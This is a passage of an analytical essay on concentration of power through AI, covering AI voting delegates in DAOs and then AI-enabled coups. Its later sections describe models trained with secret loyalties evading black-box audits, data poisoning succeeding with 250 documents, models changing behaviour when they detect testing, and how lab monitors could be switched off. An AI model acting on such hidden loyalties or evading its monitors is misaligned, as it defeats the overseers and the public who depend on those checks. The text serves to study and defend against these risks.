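where C(n, y) is the number of ways to choose y members out of n. A single member is decisive only if exactly 50 of the other 99 vote yes, which has a probability of about 8 percent. The last column of the table repeats the calculation for a proposal that each outsider supports with a probability of 60 percent.

| Members in the bloc | Yes votes from the others that make the bloc decisive | Chance if the others are evenly divided | Chance if the others lean 60 to 40 towards yes |
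|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 of 99 | 8% | 1% |
| 5 | 46 to 50 of 95 | 39% | 8% |
| 10 | 41 to 50 of 90 | 71% | 22% |
| 20 | 31 to 50 of 80 | 97% | 71% |
| 40 | 11 to 50 of 60 | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

A bloc with a tenth of the votes can decide most results because independent votes largely cancel out. Among 90 people voting at random, the number of yes votes falls between 36 and 54 about 95 percent of the time. A bloc of ten adds either ten yes votes or none, which is enough to decide most of the results in that range. If the bloc has 40 members and the other 60 voters are each equally likely to vote either way, the bloc fails to decide only about one vote in ten million. An individual member has none of this power unless the bloc votes as she would have.

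Real votes aren't random, and a small bloc rarely matters when most members agree about a proposal, as the last column shows. Other members may also vote together. If the 80 people outside a bloc of 20 include a rival bloc of 30, and the remaining 50 vote at random, the smaller bloc's chance of being decisive falls from 97 percent to 6 or 10 percent, depending on which way the rival bloc votes.

Low turnout helps the bloc if a proposal needs only a majority of the votes cast. If only 30 of the 90 members outside a bloc of ten vote, the bloc's chance of deciding the outcome rises from 71 to 93 percent. This matters because software can vote every time, while people forget or lose interest.

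### Measuring blocs instead of accounts

Most measures of concentration look at how many votes each account holds, so they would miss the fund's new bloc. Austgen, Fábrega and colleagues (2023), in *DAO Decentralization*, proposed voting-bloc entropy as an alternative. It first sorts members into blocs with the same interests, and then measures how evenly the votes are spread across those blocs. In their main version, two members belong to the same bloc if, in every vote of a chosen series, they prefer the same outcome or both hardly care. The score depends on the largest bloc:

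voting-bloc entropy = −log₂(votes of the largest bloc / all votes)

Their printed definition omits the minus sign, but a proof in the later version, *Voting-Bloc Entropy* (Fábrega, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), includes it. A score of zero means one bloc has every vote, and each additional point halves the largest bloc's share.

If all 100 members of the loan fund have different interests, the score is log₂ 100, or 6.64. When 20 of them adopt the same model, the score falls to 2.32, even though each account still holds one vote. If another 20 members then adopt a second model that votes differently, the score doesn't change, because the largest bloc still has 20 members. Austgen and colleagues allow other formulas in the second step, and Shannon entropy, which takes every bloc into account, would fall.

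Delegation can also make voting less concentrated. Suppose 60 members never vote and the other 40 vote independently. Fábrega and colleagues treat the 60 as a single bloc, the "inactivity whale", so the score is only 0.74. They show that delegation tends to raise the score when the inactive bloc is larger than any one delegate's following. If the 60 members divide their votes evenly among three delegates with different views, the score rises to 2.32.

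If all 60 choose the same model, the score stays at 0.74 because it doesn't distinguish a bloc that never votes from one that always does. Before, no proposal could pass, because only 40 people voted and 51 yes votes were needed. Now the model can pass or block any proposal.

Nobody can observe members' interests directly, so Fábrega and colleagues estimate them from voting records. They take ten proposals at a time and use an algorithm to sort the voters into three blocs. The average score was 0.74 for Uniswap and 0.54 for Aave, which would correspond to largest blocs with roughly 60 and 69 percent of the votes. With three blocs the score can't exceed 1.58, and they caution against using it to compare DAOs directly. The score did behave as expected in one test. Uniswap holds an informal poll before the binding vote so that members can work out their differences, and the score was higher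 for the polls (0.78) than for the binding votes (0.66).

An organisation worried about AI delegates also can't tell from voting records whether twenty members voted the same way because their delegates use the same model or because they each read the proposals and agreed.

### How concentrated DAO voting already is

AI delegates would join DAOs in which a few voters already decide most votes. Falk and colleagues found that the three or four largest voters could usually decide the result by themselves in votes from 2020 to 2022 at the four DAOs they studied. On average, voters used only 3 to 8 percent of all tokens, depending on the DAO, and a typical Lido vote had six or seven voters. Messias and colleagues found that an average of 2.84 voters were enough to cast half of the votes on a Compound proposal. *On Fairness Concerns in the Blockchain Ecosystem* (2024) puts the average number needed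 to reach Compound's quorum and pass a proposal at 3.25. At Uniswap, the largest voter cast 46 percent of the votes on average and the top two cast 65 percent, according to *Vote Delegation in DeFi Governance* (2025).

These figures cover only votes cast, and power looks less concentrated when the count includes delegates who didn't vote. Fritsch, Müller and Wattenhofer (2022), in *Analyzing Voting Power in Decentralized Governance*, found that in March 2022, 8 delegates held a majority of the delegated votes at Compound, 11 at Uniswap and 18 at the Ethereum Name Service (ENS), which manages readable names for blockchain addresses. *Fairness in Token Delegation* (2025) gives 13 for Compound, 16 for Uniswap and one for ENS. Differences in how the two studies collected their data may explain part of the change at ENS.

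Even fewer people could be in charge, because one person can control several addresses. An address can also represent a group. In one Compound vote in 2022, a student organisation, Blockchain at Berkeley, voted no from a shared wallet that any two of eleven key-holders could operate. *The On-Chain and Off-Chain Mechanisms of DAO-to-DAO Voting* (2026) presents this vote as an example of the influence a single outside community can have on a DAO.

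Some of the concentration comes from rules that DAOs adopted for good reasons. Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2026), in *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations*, studied 48 DAOs with large treasuries. Of the 36 that require token-holders to register before voting, holders had registered less than half of the eligible tokens in 32. Registration helps a DAO exclude tokens that shouldn't vote, such as those in its own treasury, but it also excludes many ordinary holders.

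Large voters rarely needed to overrule small ones. Fritsch and colleagues found that one large Compound delegate could have changed the outcome of five of the nine proposals they voted on. Yet large and small delegates disagreed on only 6 of 84 proposals at Compound and 1 of 10 at Uniswap. Small voters may have agreed with the large ones or followed them. Large holders may also have affected which proposals came to a vote, since a formal Uniswap proposal required 2.5 million tokens, according to Falk and colleagues. Concentration may do harm even without open conflict. Han, Lee and Li (2025), in *DAO Governance*, found that concentrated ownership reduces a platform's growth, although the platform's size and long-term incentives can soften the effect.

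### An AI voter tested on past proposals

*DAO-AI* (Capponi, Gliozzo and colleagues, 2025) simulated how an AI agent would have voted on 3,383 past proposals from eight DAOs, including Aave, Uniswap, Lido and Arbitrum. The agent ran on gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. For each proposal, software tools collected the text and voting record, rated the tone of the forum discussion, tracked how the votes had come in, and looked up changes in the token's price around the vote. The model was told to maximise the organisation's long-term growth, and it then chose an option and wrote a justification.

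Capponi and colleagues report that the agent chose the winning option in 92.5 percent of cases, compared with an average of 76.6 percent for human voters who had taken part in at least five votes. On another average they report, the agent had almost no advantage, scoring 0.912 to the humans' 0.908.

Most of the proposals were easy to predict because the winning option received 94 percent of the voting power on average. In 156 contested cases, where it received 60 percent or less, the agent's agreement with the result fell to 54.2 percent. The agent still agreed with 91.7 percent of results when it had only the information available at the start, so access to the running tally doesn't explain its high overall agreement. A tendency to approve proposals might explain more of it. On proposals with two options, the agent matched 99 percent of results when the proposal called for a change, but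 only 64 percent when it didn't. Capponi and colleagues compare the agent with human voters, but comparing it with a simple rule such as "always approve" would have shown how much its reasoning contributed.

The agent's agreement with the result also doesn't mean that it chose well. On two-option proposals, the token's price rose after 46 to 52 percent of the decisions the agent endorsed, and after 46 to 48 percent of those the DAOs made. Capponi and colleagues read this as a sign that the agent's choices make economic sense, but both ranges are close to chance, and a price change within a few days is weak evidence of long-term growth.

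No member gave the agent any preferences, so the experiment can't show whether it would represent a particular member. When the agent's choice matches the result, it matches the majority of tokens, which may belong to three or four large holders. If thousands of small holders delegated to such an agent, turnout would rise, but their votes might mostly add to majorities that the large holders had already secured. In the contested cases, however, the agent's choice matched that of 67 percent of individual voters on average but only 45 percent of the voting power, so it was closer to the many small voters than to the few large ones. With only 156 cases and one model, this is a weak basis for predicting how AI delegates would behave.

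The experiment also tested one agent at a time, so it can't show what happens when a large share of the members use the same agent, or when someone tampers with it. Little other research fills this gap. *Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews 118 academic papers on AI agents and blockchains and describes the work on AI participation in governance as isolated.

### Why several models may not be enough

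Members could avoid forming one large bloc by spreading their votes across several models. This works less well if the models make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Two models choosing independently among three equally tempting wrong answers would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture made more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models made similar errors even when they came from different companies.

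Shashwat Goel and colleagues reported a related trend in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025). Models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable. Both studies predate the models that organisations use in late 2026, and both used questions with a correct answer, which differ from votes about what a fund should value.

A simple calculation shows how much shared errors matter. Suppose the loan fund asks three models whether a borrower is sound and follows the majority. Each model is wrong in 10 percent of cases. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong in only

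3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8 percent

of cases. If all three fail on exactly the same borrowers, the majority is wrong in 10 percent, and the second and third models add nothing. If half of each model's errors come from a weakness that all three share, and the rest are independent, the figure is about 5.8 percent. The fund still gains from using three models, but much less than it might expect.

Members who divide their votes between models from different providers also limit what one company can do on purpose, a benefit this calculation leaves out. Two models may both underrate cafés because they learned from similar text, but an employee at one provider can't change the other provider's model. An outsider could still exploit a weakness the models share, for example by putting a misleading passage in a proposal that every model reads.

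### What AI delegates could improve

The strongest argument for AI delegates is low turnout. Balietti and colleagues cite research in which turnout had fallen to 1 or 2 percent of eligible voters. Small holders have good reasons not to vote. Proposals are frequent and technical, one small vote rarely changes anything, and DAOs that vote on the blockchain charge a transaction fee. Messias and colleagues found that a vote cost $7.88 on average and up to $294. A delegate can read the proposals for many people and pay the fee once.

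Human delegates offer the same savings, but some don't vote. Fritsch and colleagues found that in March 2022, Uniswap's second-largest delegate held votes from almost 12.8 million tokens and had never used them. An AI delegate would at least vote, and it could explain each decision to every member who asked, which a person with thousands of followers can't do.

Small holders could also use a shared delegate to counter large ones. If three investors hold 40 percent of the tokens, a thousand people voting separately are unlikely to outvote them. They have a better chance if the delegate casts all their votes the same way, and they may not mind forming a bloc.

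However, a delegate that reaches many inactive members gains a lot of power. If holders normally vote with 5 percent of tokens, a single model needs delegations from only another 5 percent to match all existing voters combined. The members who delegate to it are also likely to be those who pay the least attention, since they delegated to avoid reading proposals. They would be slow to notice if the model's votes changed.

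How much delegation increases participation therefore depends on what members still do themselves. A member who compares delegates' past votes before choosing one, and reviews its decisions every few months, participates more than someone who never votes. But accepting the default delegate when opening an account mostly increases the power of whoever set the default.

### Personal models

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, has proposed giving each member a delegate, a personal model that votes according to that member's preferences. In the loan fund, one member might tell hers to support young businesses even at some risk, while another tells his to protect the fund's savings. The two delegates would vote differently on many proposals, even if they ran on the same underlying model. A well-designed delegate could also refer an important question to its member when her instructions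 don't settle it.

How much members' instructions break up the bloc depends on how often they settle the vote. Suppose 20 members have personal delegates on one model, and the instructions of ten of them cover a particular proposal. The other ten delegates follow the model's own leanings. If the ten instructed votes are as varied as everyone else's, the bloc's chance of being decisive falls from 97 to 71 percent. On a new or highly technical proposal, few members will have given relevant instructions, so the bloc could return to its full size.

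Members can test whether their delegates' votes reflect their individual instructions. They could give the model two opposite sets of instructions, run it on last year's proposals and count how often the votes differ. If a delegate told to take risks and one told to avoid them vote alike on nearly everything, the model or its standard instructions are determining the votes. But a provider that wanted to influence only one important vote could pass this test, because its model would follow members' instructions the rest of the time.

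Personal delegates are also harder to run. Each needs access to its member's preferences, which may be private, and if the delegates vote separately on the blockchain, each vote again incurs a fee. Half of the 48 DAOs studied in *On Exercising Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2026) avoid that fee by voting off the blockchain.

### Caps on AI voting power

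A more direct remedy is to limit the share of votes that AI delegates, or any one model, may cast. The earlier table shows that the limit has to be low. A model limited to ten votes in the loan fund would still be decisive in 71 percent of evenly divided votes, and one limited to five would be decisive in 39 percent.

The fund must also decide what to do when 20 members choose a model that is allowed to cast only five votes. If it turns 15 of them away, they might not vote at all. If it counts each member's vote as a quarter of a vote, it penalises them for their choice of software. It could instead require members above the limit to confirm their votes personally, which would preserve their voting rights and lead some of them to read the proposal.

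A cap is easier to enforce in the fund than in a DAO, because the fund knows its 100 members and can require each delegate's operator to declare which model it uses, while a DAO often sees only addresses. Quadratic voting has a similar problem. It restrains large holders by giving a holder of n tokens only √n votes, but Fábrega and colleagues note that a holder can evade this by spreading tokens over many addresses. *Concave is the New Linear* (2026) argues that such splitting defeats this whole family of rules. The operator of a popular AI delegate could likewise present it as fifty unrelated delegates. Even the fund can't detect a member who asks a chatbot how to vote and fills in the form herself, although her vote also belongs to the model's bloc.

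Rules about timing can help without anyone having to identify the model behind the votes. Pahari and colleagues found that 11 of their 48 DAOs leave one to seven days between a proposal and the start of voting, while eight leave none or almost none. Three DAOs, Angle, Origin and Frax, extend the vote by two days if a proposal reaches its quorum late. Such delays give people time to notice a sudden wave of identical votes and respond with their own. Many of the DAOs also let a trusted group veto a result, which would stop a captured bloc more reliably. But the veto is another choke point, controlled by the people who hold it, and Pahari and colleagues conclude that it undermines the decentralised control that DAOs promise.

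## From control of models to seizure of power

The loan fund's engineers can misdirect its money, but nobody outside the fund has to obey them. Control of a model matters far more if the model commands soldiers, runs ministries or builds other models. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that a small group, or even one person, could use AI to seize power, even in an established democracy.

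They have in mind AI that outperforms the best human experts at tasks such as designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people and hacking. In April 2025 they considered existing models far below this level, but noted that many researchers and industry leaders thought AI could plausibly reach it within five or ten years.

Leaders have always needed the cooperation of other people, who could refuse. AI could replace those people with models that obey whoever shapes them, and that person could hide what they did. If many institutions also rely on the same few models, whoever controls one of those models could take control of a state.

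### Why a coup needs other people

In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson distinguishes two kinds of coup. In a military coup, officers use troops to take over the government. In an executive coup, a head of state who gained office lawfully removes the checks on his power one by one, for example by filling the courts with loyalists, until nobody can stop him. Davidson's main example of this is Venezuela. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, according to Forethought, but they rarely happen in mature democracies.

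Davidson bases his account of military coups on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. Soldiers don't want to fight each other, so most side with whoever they expect to win. The plotters therefore try to convince everyone that they have already won. They take over a radio station, announce that the generals support them and occupy a few important buildings. If nobody objects, the announcement becomes believable. A tenth of an army can win this way even if most of the other soldiers dislike the new regime, because none of them knows how many comrades feel the same.

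The plotters still need that tenth, and afterwards they need much of the rest of society. Davidson mentions a coup in Ghana after which widespread discontent led the country to return to more democratic government. The leader of an executive coup also depends on officials with some ethical standards, and has to offer them a justification they can accept.

Suppose, for illustration, that an illegal order has to pass through 200 people, and each has an independent 5 percent chance of refusing or reporting it. The probability that nobody does is 0.95²⁰⁰, or about one in 29,000. If machines that always obey replace 180 of these people, the probability rises to 0.95²⁰, or 36 percent. Real people don't decide independently, because they watch what others do, as Singh's soldiers would, so 200 people may be a weaker barrier than the calculation suggests.

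### Three risk factors

Forethought identifies three developments that would reduce a leader's need for willing accomplices.

An AI workforce has a singular loyalty if it serves one leader or a small group above everyone else. Loyalty here refers to how a model behaves and doesn't imply feelings. It can be open, as it would be if a president announced that all government models will put his directives first.

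*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon, Lamerton and colleagues, 2026) defines a secretly loyal model as one that advances the interests of a specific actor, called the principal, without operators, auditors or users knowing about the loyalty. The principal could be a foreign state or an executive at the company that built the model.

Exclusive access gives a few people capabilities far beyond anyone else's. They might be the only ones with a model that can break into military networks, or with millions of copies of a superhuman political strategist.

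| Risk factor | Where it can arise | What else a seizure of state power would need |
|---|---|---|
| Singular loyalty | Inside one organisation, if its leader can set the rules for its models | The organisation must be the army or the government, or be able to overpower them |
| Secret loyalty | Inside one developer, during training | The army, the government or many other institutions must adopt the model or its successors |
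| Exclusive access | Inside one developer or government | Everyone else must lack comparable models with which to defend themselves |

Singular loyalty, secret loyalty and exclusive access can all start in a single organisation, but only an organisation with great coercive power can turn a singular loyalty directly into a coup. A shopkeeper whose AI agents obey only him, for example, still has no power beyond his shop. A secret loyalty has to spread beyond the organisation where it starts, and the power gained from exclusive access depends on how far behind everyone else is.

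The risk factors also reinforce each other. In one of Forethought's fictional scenarios, the head of a US government AI project gradually replaces his researchers with models that answer only to him. He orders them to make every later model secretly loyal to him, and each generation passes the loyalty on to the next. Nobody outside the project can detect this, because its capabilities are far ahead of everyone else's. The army then buys drones, tanks and communication networks that run on these models. When the project head disagrees with the president, he has robots surround the White House.

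### How soon machines could replace soldiers and officials

A coup that relies on AI workers can't happen until somebody has deployed them. Armed forces are cautious about doing so, and robots that can fully replace soldiers don't exist yet. Governments can also be slow to give AI real work. Albania, for example, named the AI system Diella a minister before defining its role in awarding contracts.

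Forethought accepts that full automation will take time, but it expects rivalry between states to speed up adoption. An army that fears losing a war may deploy weapons before it has settled whose orders they should follow. A coup also wouldn't require full automation, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions. In the interview, Davidson suggests that 10 percent of military AI systems might be enough if the other 90 percent did nothing during a constitutional crisis.

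A head of state could also begin a seizure of power by using AI for civilian government work. Governments have legal powers that they rarely use fully because they lack staff. With cheap AI labour, a leader could watch far more people and prosecute opponents for offences that officials normally ignore. This route doesn't require robots and would be easier to start under existing law.

The law may restrain automated forces less than human ones. American soldiers swear loyalty to the Constitution, and Davidson says they strongly expect their colleagues to obey the law. He thinks it might currently be legal to program military robots simply to follow the commander-in-chief. Legislators could close this gap, but they would have to do so before the robots arrived.

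Physical obstacles are most serious for the scenario in which a company secretly builds its own army. Forethought argues that AI could design weapons and run factories without human workers who might expose the plan. It cites a rough estimate that humanoid robots cost $18 an hour to run and could fall below $1 after production expands, but it admits that matching people at all physical tasks will take significant technical progress. A robot factory would also need land, materials and electricity, which inspectors could notice even if nobody worked there. This scenario therefore needs more unproven steps than one in which a leader misuses existing state forces.

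Slow adoption is a good reason to doubt that a military coup of this kind is close, but it is a much weaker objection inside the companies that develop AI. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, report that Claude wrote more than 90 percent of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase as of November 2026. By Anthropic's own measure, the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" rose from under 1 percent in February to 26 percent in August. "Leads" means that the model does most of a task from a general request while people supervise, correct and approve the work. People still set the direction and make the major decisions, such as whether to release a model. But the companies where somebody could plant a secret loyalty in a model may also be the first institutions to replace many of their workers with AI.

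### Training models to refuse

A developer can train its models to refuse to help with a coup, which could make a coup harder than it is today. A general who needs 200 soldiers can keep looking until he finds enough who are willing, but if a model reliably refuses, every copy of it will too. This uniformity is dangerous if the training fails, because then every copy will obey.

Developers write down how their models should behave in documents that Forethought calls model specs, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution. Forethought recommends that these documents tell models to follow the law and to refuse to help anyone evade a developer's security or insert a secret loyalty. It also recommends that government models serve no party's interests, and that models in private organisations refuse to help executives undermine oversight by the board or shareholders. Under a rule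 like that, the loan fund's model would refuse to help an engineer hide a change from the members.

These rules can be hard to apply. In a constitutional crisis, a court and a president may each claim that the other is breaking the law, and a model may have too little information to judge. Much of the work that could support a coup also looks innocent. Lobbying is legal, and a programmer has to find a security flaw before fixing it. A plotter could divide the work into many tasks that look harmless individually, so Forethought recommends that developers also keep logs and look for patterns across them.

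Somebody also has to decide what an unclear rule means. If a model follows what the rule's writers intended, they gain power through intentions that nobody else can see in the text. If it follows a committee's interpretation, the committee could use the model to stage a coup. If it interprets the text alone, someone may find a loophole. Forethought recommends testing models on an enormous number of edge cases, including absurd ones, and choosing the principles that fail catastrophically least often, though it doesn't claim to have solved the problem.

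Even a perfect rule doesn't bind someone who can retrain the model. Forethought points out that employees at AI developers already use "helpful-only" models, which have few safety restrictions. It therefore recommends that several people approve access to such models and that separate teams control different stages of development. It also recommends taking a digital fingerprint of a model's weights after training, so that people can check later whether the weights have changed. Senior executives are the hardest to restrain because they can demand exceptions for themselves.

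A leader determined to seize power might remove these safeguards. Forethought replies that many people would take power if they had an easy opportunity but wouldn't work for years to create one. Removing a safeguard that other powerful people value would also alert them.

Contracts can add another limit, because a government can't change a supplier's terms by itself. In its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic kept its restrictions but lost defence business over them. A supplier that depends more on government orders might have given in.

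Refusal training is therefore a strong reason to doubt scenarios in which a user, an operator or a government customer misuses somebody else's model. It protects much less against the people who run the developer, unless others inside or outside the company can stop them from changing the model.

### Whether anyone would notice and speak up

Training a large model involves many people, and any of them could expose a plot. Forethought agreed in 2025 that this was a barrier at the time, judging that it would be very difficult to insert a secret loyalty into a prominent model unnoticed because the work required so much technical effort.

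It predicts that the barrier will weaken as AI takes over that work. A chief executive who once had to persuade 20 engineers could instead give an order to models that don't report it. Most of the remaining staff might never see the work.

*AI Integrity* (2026) describes the usual insider as someone in a company who tampers with a model out of ideology, a grievance or recruitment by a foreign state. Such insiders know the system and have legitimate access to it, but they can do only what their own access and expertise allow, and they risk criminal prosecution. These limits would be much looser for an executive with a large AI workforce.

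People already review very little of what AI agents do inside the leading companies. Pistillo and colleagues calculate from OpenAI's figures that its monitoring escalated 0.001 to 0.01 percent of internal coding sessions for review. At Anthropic, AI monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week on the most-used internal platform, and people review about 50. All of these figures rely on data from the companies, which choose what to measure.

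Automated monitoring can still help people react quickly. In one incident at OpenAI, a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, though 2.5 hours passed before anyone stopped the run. But Pistillo and colleagues mainly worry about agents that act against their company's wishes. An executive who wanted the behaviour could try to switch off the monitor or exempt their own project. Pistillo and colleagues also note that nobody has published a test of how well the human reviewers catch problems. They propose testing this by planting harmless flaws, much as US airport security projects images of fake weapons onto screeners' X-ray displays.

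Many employees remain willing to speak publicly. Pistillo and colleagues cite an open statement on pacing AI development signed by 1,386 employees of leading AI companies. Signing a statement with colleagues is much safer than revealing an employer's secret, so Forethought recommends secure reporting channels and legal protection against retaliation. It also proposes that models alert independent parties if somebody asks them for help with a coup.

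Whistle-blowers are a strong obstacle to a seizure of power as long as dozens of people understand how a company trains its models. That obstacle weakens with each part of the training process that nobody reviews, even if the company employs as many people as before.

### Searching a model for a hidden aim

If nobody reports a secret loyalty, auditors have to find it in the model. Researchers have tested this by giving models a hidden aim and seeing whether others can discover it.

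In a 2025 exercise at Anthropic, Marks and colleagues had some teams look for a hidden objective that others had trained into a model. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) reports that methods for examining a model's internal workings could recover the objective, but asking the model about it never worked under realistic conditions.

Lamerton and Roger then tested secret loyalties directly. They trained three sizes of Qwen-2.5, an open-weight model, the largest with 32 billion parameters. In a narrow set of conversations, the models were trained to encourage users to take harmful actions that would benefit a particular politician. Each model did this in about 70 percent of new conversations of the intended kind, and in at most 1 percent of otherwise similar conversations about other politicians.

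The auditors had only black-box access, meaning they could send the models text and read the answers. They worked at five levels of knowledge, from knowing only that a model might have a hidden aim to knowing everything about the loyalty. At each level, Lamerton and Roger used five methods, such as asking directly or writing the start of an answer for the model to continue, and collected 30 answers per method from each model.

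| What the auditors knew | Result for the three main models |
|---|---|
| A model can have hidden aims | No revealing answers |
| A model can have secret loyalties | No revealing answers |
| Which situations activate the loyalty, but not whom it serves | No revealing answers |
| Whom the loyalty serves, but not what activates it | 0 to 17 percent of answers, depending on method and model |

At the level where auditors knew the politician, the percentages work out to 21 revealing answers out of 450, or just under 5 percent. An automated auditing agent called Petri did no better when it didn't know whom the loyalty served. When it knew everything, people who read its transcripts found the loyal behaviour in 40 to 50 percent of audits. But the smallest Qwen model gave loyal-looking answers in 70 percent of audits even without the special training, so a positive result could easily be a false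 alarm.

A low detection rate is less discouraging if auditors can ask many times. If 5 percent of answers about the actual beneficiary revealed the loyalty, and the answers were independent, 59 answers would give a 95 percent chance of at least one revealing answer. Checking 1,000 possible beneficiaries would take 59,000 answers, which software could collect, leaving people to examine the suspicious ones. But in three further versions of the medium-sized model, the same methods produced only 2 revealing answers out of 450, and none from one of the versions. At that overall rate, auditors would need more than ten times as many answers.

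Kwon and colleagues regard the principal as a useful starting point for defenders, because a secret loyalty must benefit somebody, whereas an aim that emerges by accident in training may have no beneficiary. The audits support this, since the black-box methods in the table worked only once auditors knew the principal's name. Suspects would be fairly easy to choose if a government bought the model from one company, but harder if the principal might be a little-known employee or an intermediary for a foreign state.

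Another option is to search the training data. Lamerton and Roger had an AI monitor rate samples for signs of trouble, and it identified planted examples even when they made up a small share of the data, though less precisely as they became rarer. This method requires access to the training data, which customers of a closed model don't have.

An outsider might also try to influence a model by placing documents where a developer will collect them for training. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) investigated how many documents this would take in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. In their main experiment, they trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, using 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents meant to make a model produce gibberish whenever it encountered a certain phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents, but 250 were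 enough for every size of model. For the largest, those 250 documents made up only 0.00016 percent of the training text.

The result contradicts, for simple behaviours, the assumption that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of the data, which would make large models harder to poison. It doesn't show that 250 documents could make a model serve a politician. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* describes two scales that Kwon and colleagues use to compare such threats: how wide a range of situations activates the behaviour, and how freely the model chooses what to do. Producing gibberish after a fixed phrase ranks lowest on both. The loyalty that Forethought fears most would operate in almost any situation and rely on the model's own judgement. Even the narrow loyalty that Lamerton and Roger studied took much more training than a simple trigger. Souly and colleagues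 also found, in a related test, that further training on clean data gradually weakened a planted behaviour.

Some results suggest that more capable models could be harder to audit. Anthropic's researchers deliberately trained a test model, Hacker-Opus, to be misaligned, and Pistillo and colleagues report that standard evaluations failed to distinguish it from models in normal use. They add that models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them and change their behaviour. However, auditors inside a developer can examine weights, training data and code, which Lamerton and Roger's auditors couldn't do.

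None of these experiments involved a real plot. Kwon and colleagues mention a deployed frontier model that systematically consulted one person's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. People outside the company could observe this, and the behaviour alone doesn't prove that anyone trained the model to serve that person. It is clearly possible to hide a narrow loyalty in a small model from black-box auditors, but it remains unknown whether someone could hide a broad loyalty in a leading model from auditors with full access.

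### Rival developers

Suppose one company's models are secretly loyal to its chief executive. If three other companies have equally good models, a government can use them to check the first company's code, monitor its agents and defend against attacks. The chief executive would control only one of several suppliers and have no exclusive access to anything.

Forethought agrees that rivals reduce the risk, and says the danger is significantly greater if only one project leads. But it gives three reasons to expect fewer rivals: training costs are rising, governments may merge projects for security, and the first company to automate AI research might pull far ahead.

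How far the leader pulls ahead depends on how much automation speeds up research. A leader that automates its research three months before its nearest rival makes six months' worth of ordinary progress in that time if automation doubles its speed, and 30 months' worth if automation makes it ten times faster. A rival six months behind can probably still recognise and resist what the leader's models do, but one 30 months behind may not even understand the methods. According to Pistillo and colleagues, the evaluation organisation METR found that internal AI systems were probably helping Anthropic improve its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the earlier rate. That is closer to the doubling case, but it covers only one company and one kind of task, and the speed-up could grow.

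Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* places the greatest concern at about the same stage. It argues that tampering with training becomes potentially catastrophic once models match human experts at AI research, because a secretly loyal model could then influence the development of its successors.

80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* lists several developments that could keep power spread out. Automated research might run into limits quickly and let others catch up. Competition could give ordinary customers increasingly capable models, and AI could make it easier for citizens to take part in decisions. It also notes that seizing one institution, even a powerful government, doesn't give anyone control over all the others, so courts, regional governments and foreign states could still resist.

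Competition between AI companies does little to prevent a coup by a head of state who already has authority over the whole army. If the law requires every military model to obey the president, he will control them all even if the government buys them from four different companies. Rival companies are a much better defence against secret loyalties or exclusive access than against an open loyalty that the government demands. They help only if the government uses their models and the models don't all share the same flaw.

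### Losing influence without a seizure of power

People could also lose power without anyone plotting to take it or giving an illegal order. In 2025, Jan Kulveit and colleagues called this possibility gradual disempowerment. In this scenario, people delegate more and more decisions to AI, institutions come to need people less, and people's influence fades.

Each step the loan fund takes might be sensible. The members let the model approve small loans because it makes fewer mistakes than they do, and later let it approve large ones. They stop meeting each month. Ten years later they still have their votes and the engineers are honest, but none of the members can judge a loan and the fund has no other way to lend, so they approve whatever the model proposes.

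In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) set out the steps that would make such a loss permanent for humanity as a whole. People transfer important authority to AI, their influence over events declines, and then they lose every realistic way of restoring it. Delegation alone doesn't make the loss permanent, because people may keep the right to decide, the ability to replace the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. The loan fund's members could still recover if they were able to hire someone to teach them lending, or to close the fund and move their money elsewhere. The analysis is conceptual and gives no estimate of how likely a permanent loss is.

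The same thing could happen to citizens. 80,000 Hours argues that governments have a selfish reason to look after their people, since healthy and educated workers pay more tax. If AI companies supplied most of the revenue, that reason would weaken. Forethought compares this with countries rich in oil or minerals, where governments that rely on resource income often become less accountable. The comparison is suggestive, but a country that already has strong courts and free elections when the money arrives may be better able to keep its government accountable.

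Most defences against a coup don't work when each step towards taking power is lawful. A model that obeys the law perfectly will help with each step, auditors will find no hidden aim, and whistle-blowers will have no crime to report. Members can protect themselves only by keeping the ability to make decisions and using it often enough to know they still have it.

The two dangers can overlap. 80,000 Hours describes a fictional national council whose proposals, forecasts and security systems all come from one company's models. The models subtly favour the company, and by 2035 its executives could take over the council by force but have no need to. If the council's members discovered the bias, they would have to investigate it with the company's models, or with weaker ones that can't detect it.

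## Skill-building among members and staff

The loan fund's members could relearn how to judge applications, and some could learn to check the model and the engineers who run it. What they learn matters, because a course in writing better prompts might save members time but would leave the engineers as hard to check as before.

### Five skills

| Skill | What a member of the fund could do with it | Effect on a choke point |
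|---|---|---|
| Using a model | Have it summarise an application or draft a proposal | None, and the fund may come to rely on the model more |
| Questioning its output | Notice that the reason given for rejecting a café ignores the café's accounts | Slight, because it exposes only errors visible in a single case |
| Testing it systematically | Rerun old applications after every change and count the decisions that differ | Exposes quiet changes and shows whether a replacement is good enough |
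| Running it | Restart the model, restore an old prompt or start the fallback | Increases the number of people who would have to refuse before lending stopped |
| Changing it | Rewrite the prompt or fit another model to the fund's rules | Shortens the time needed to replace the model or the engineers |

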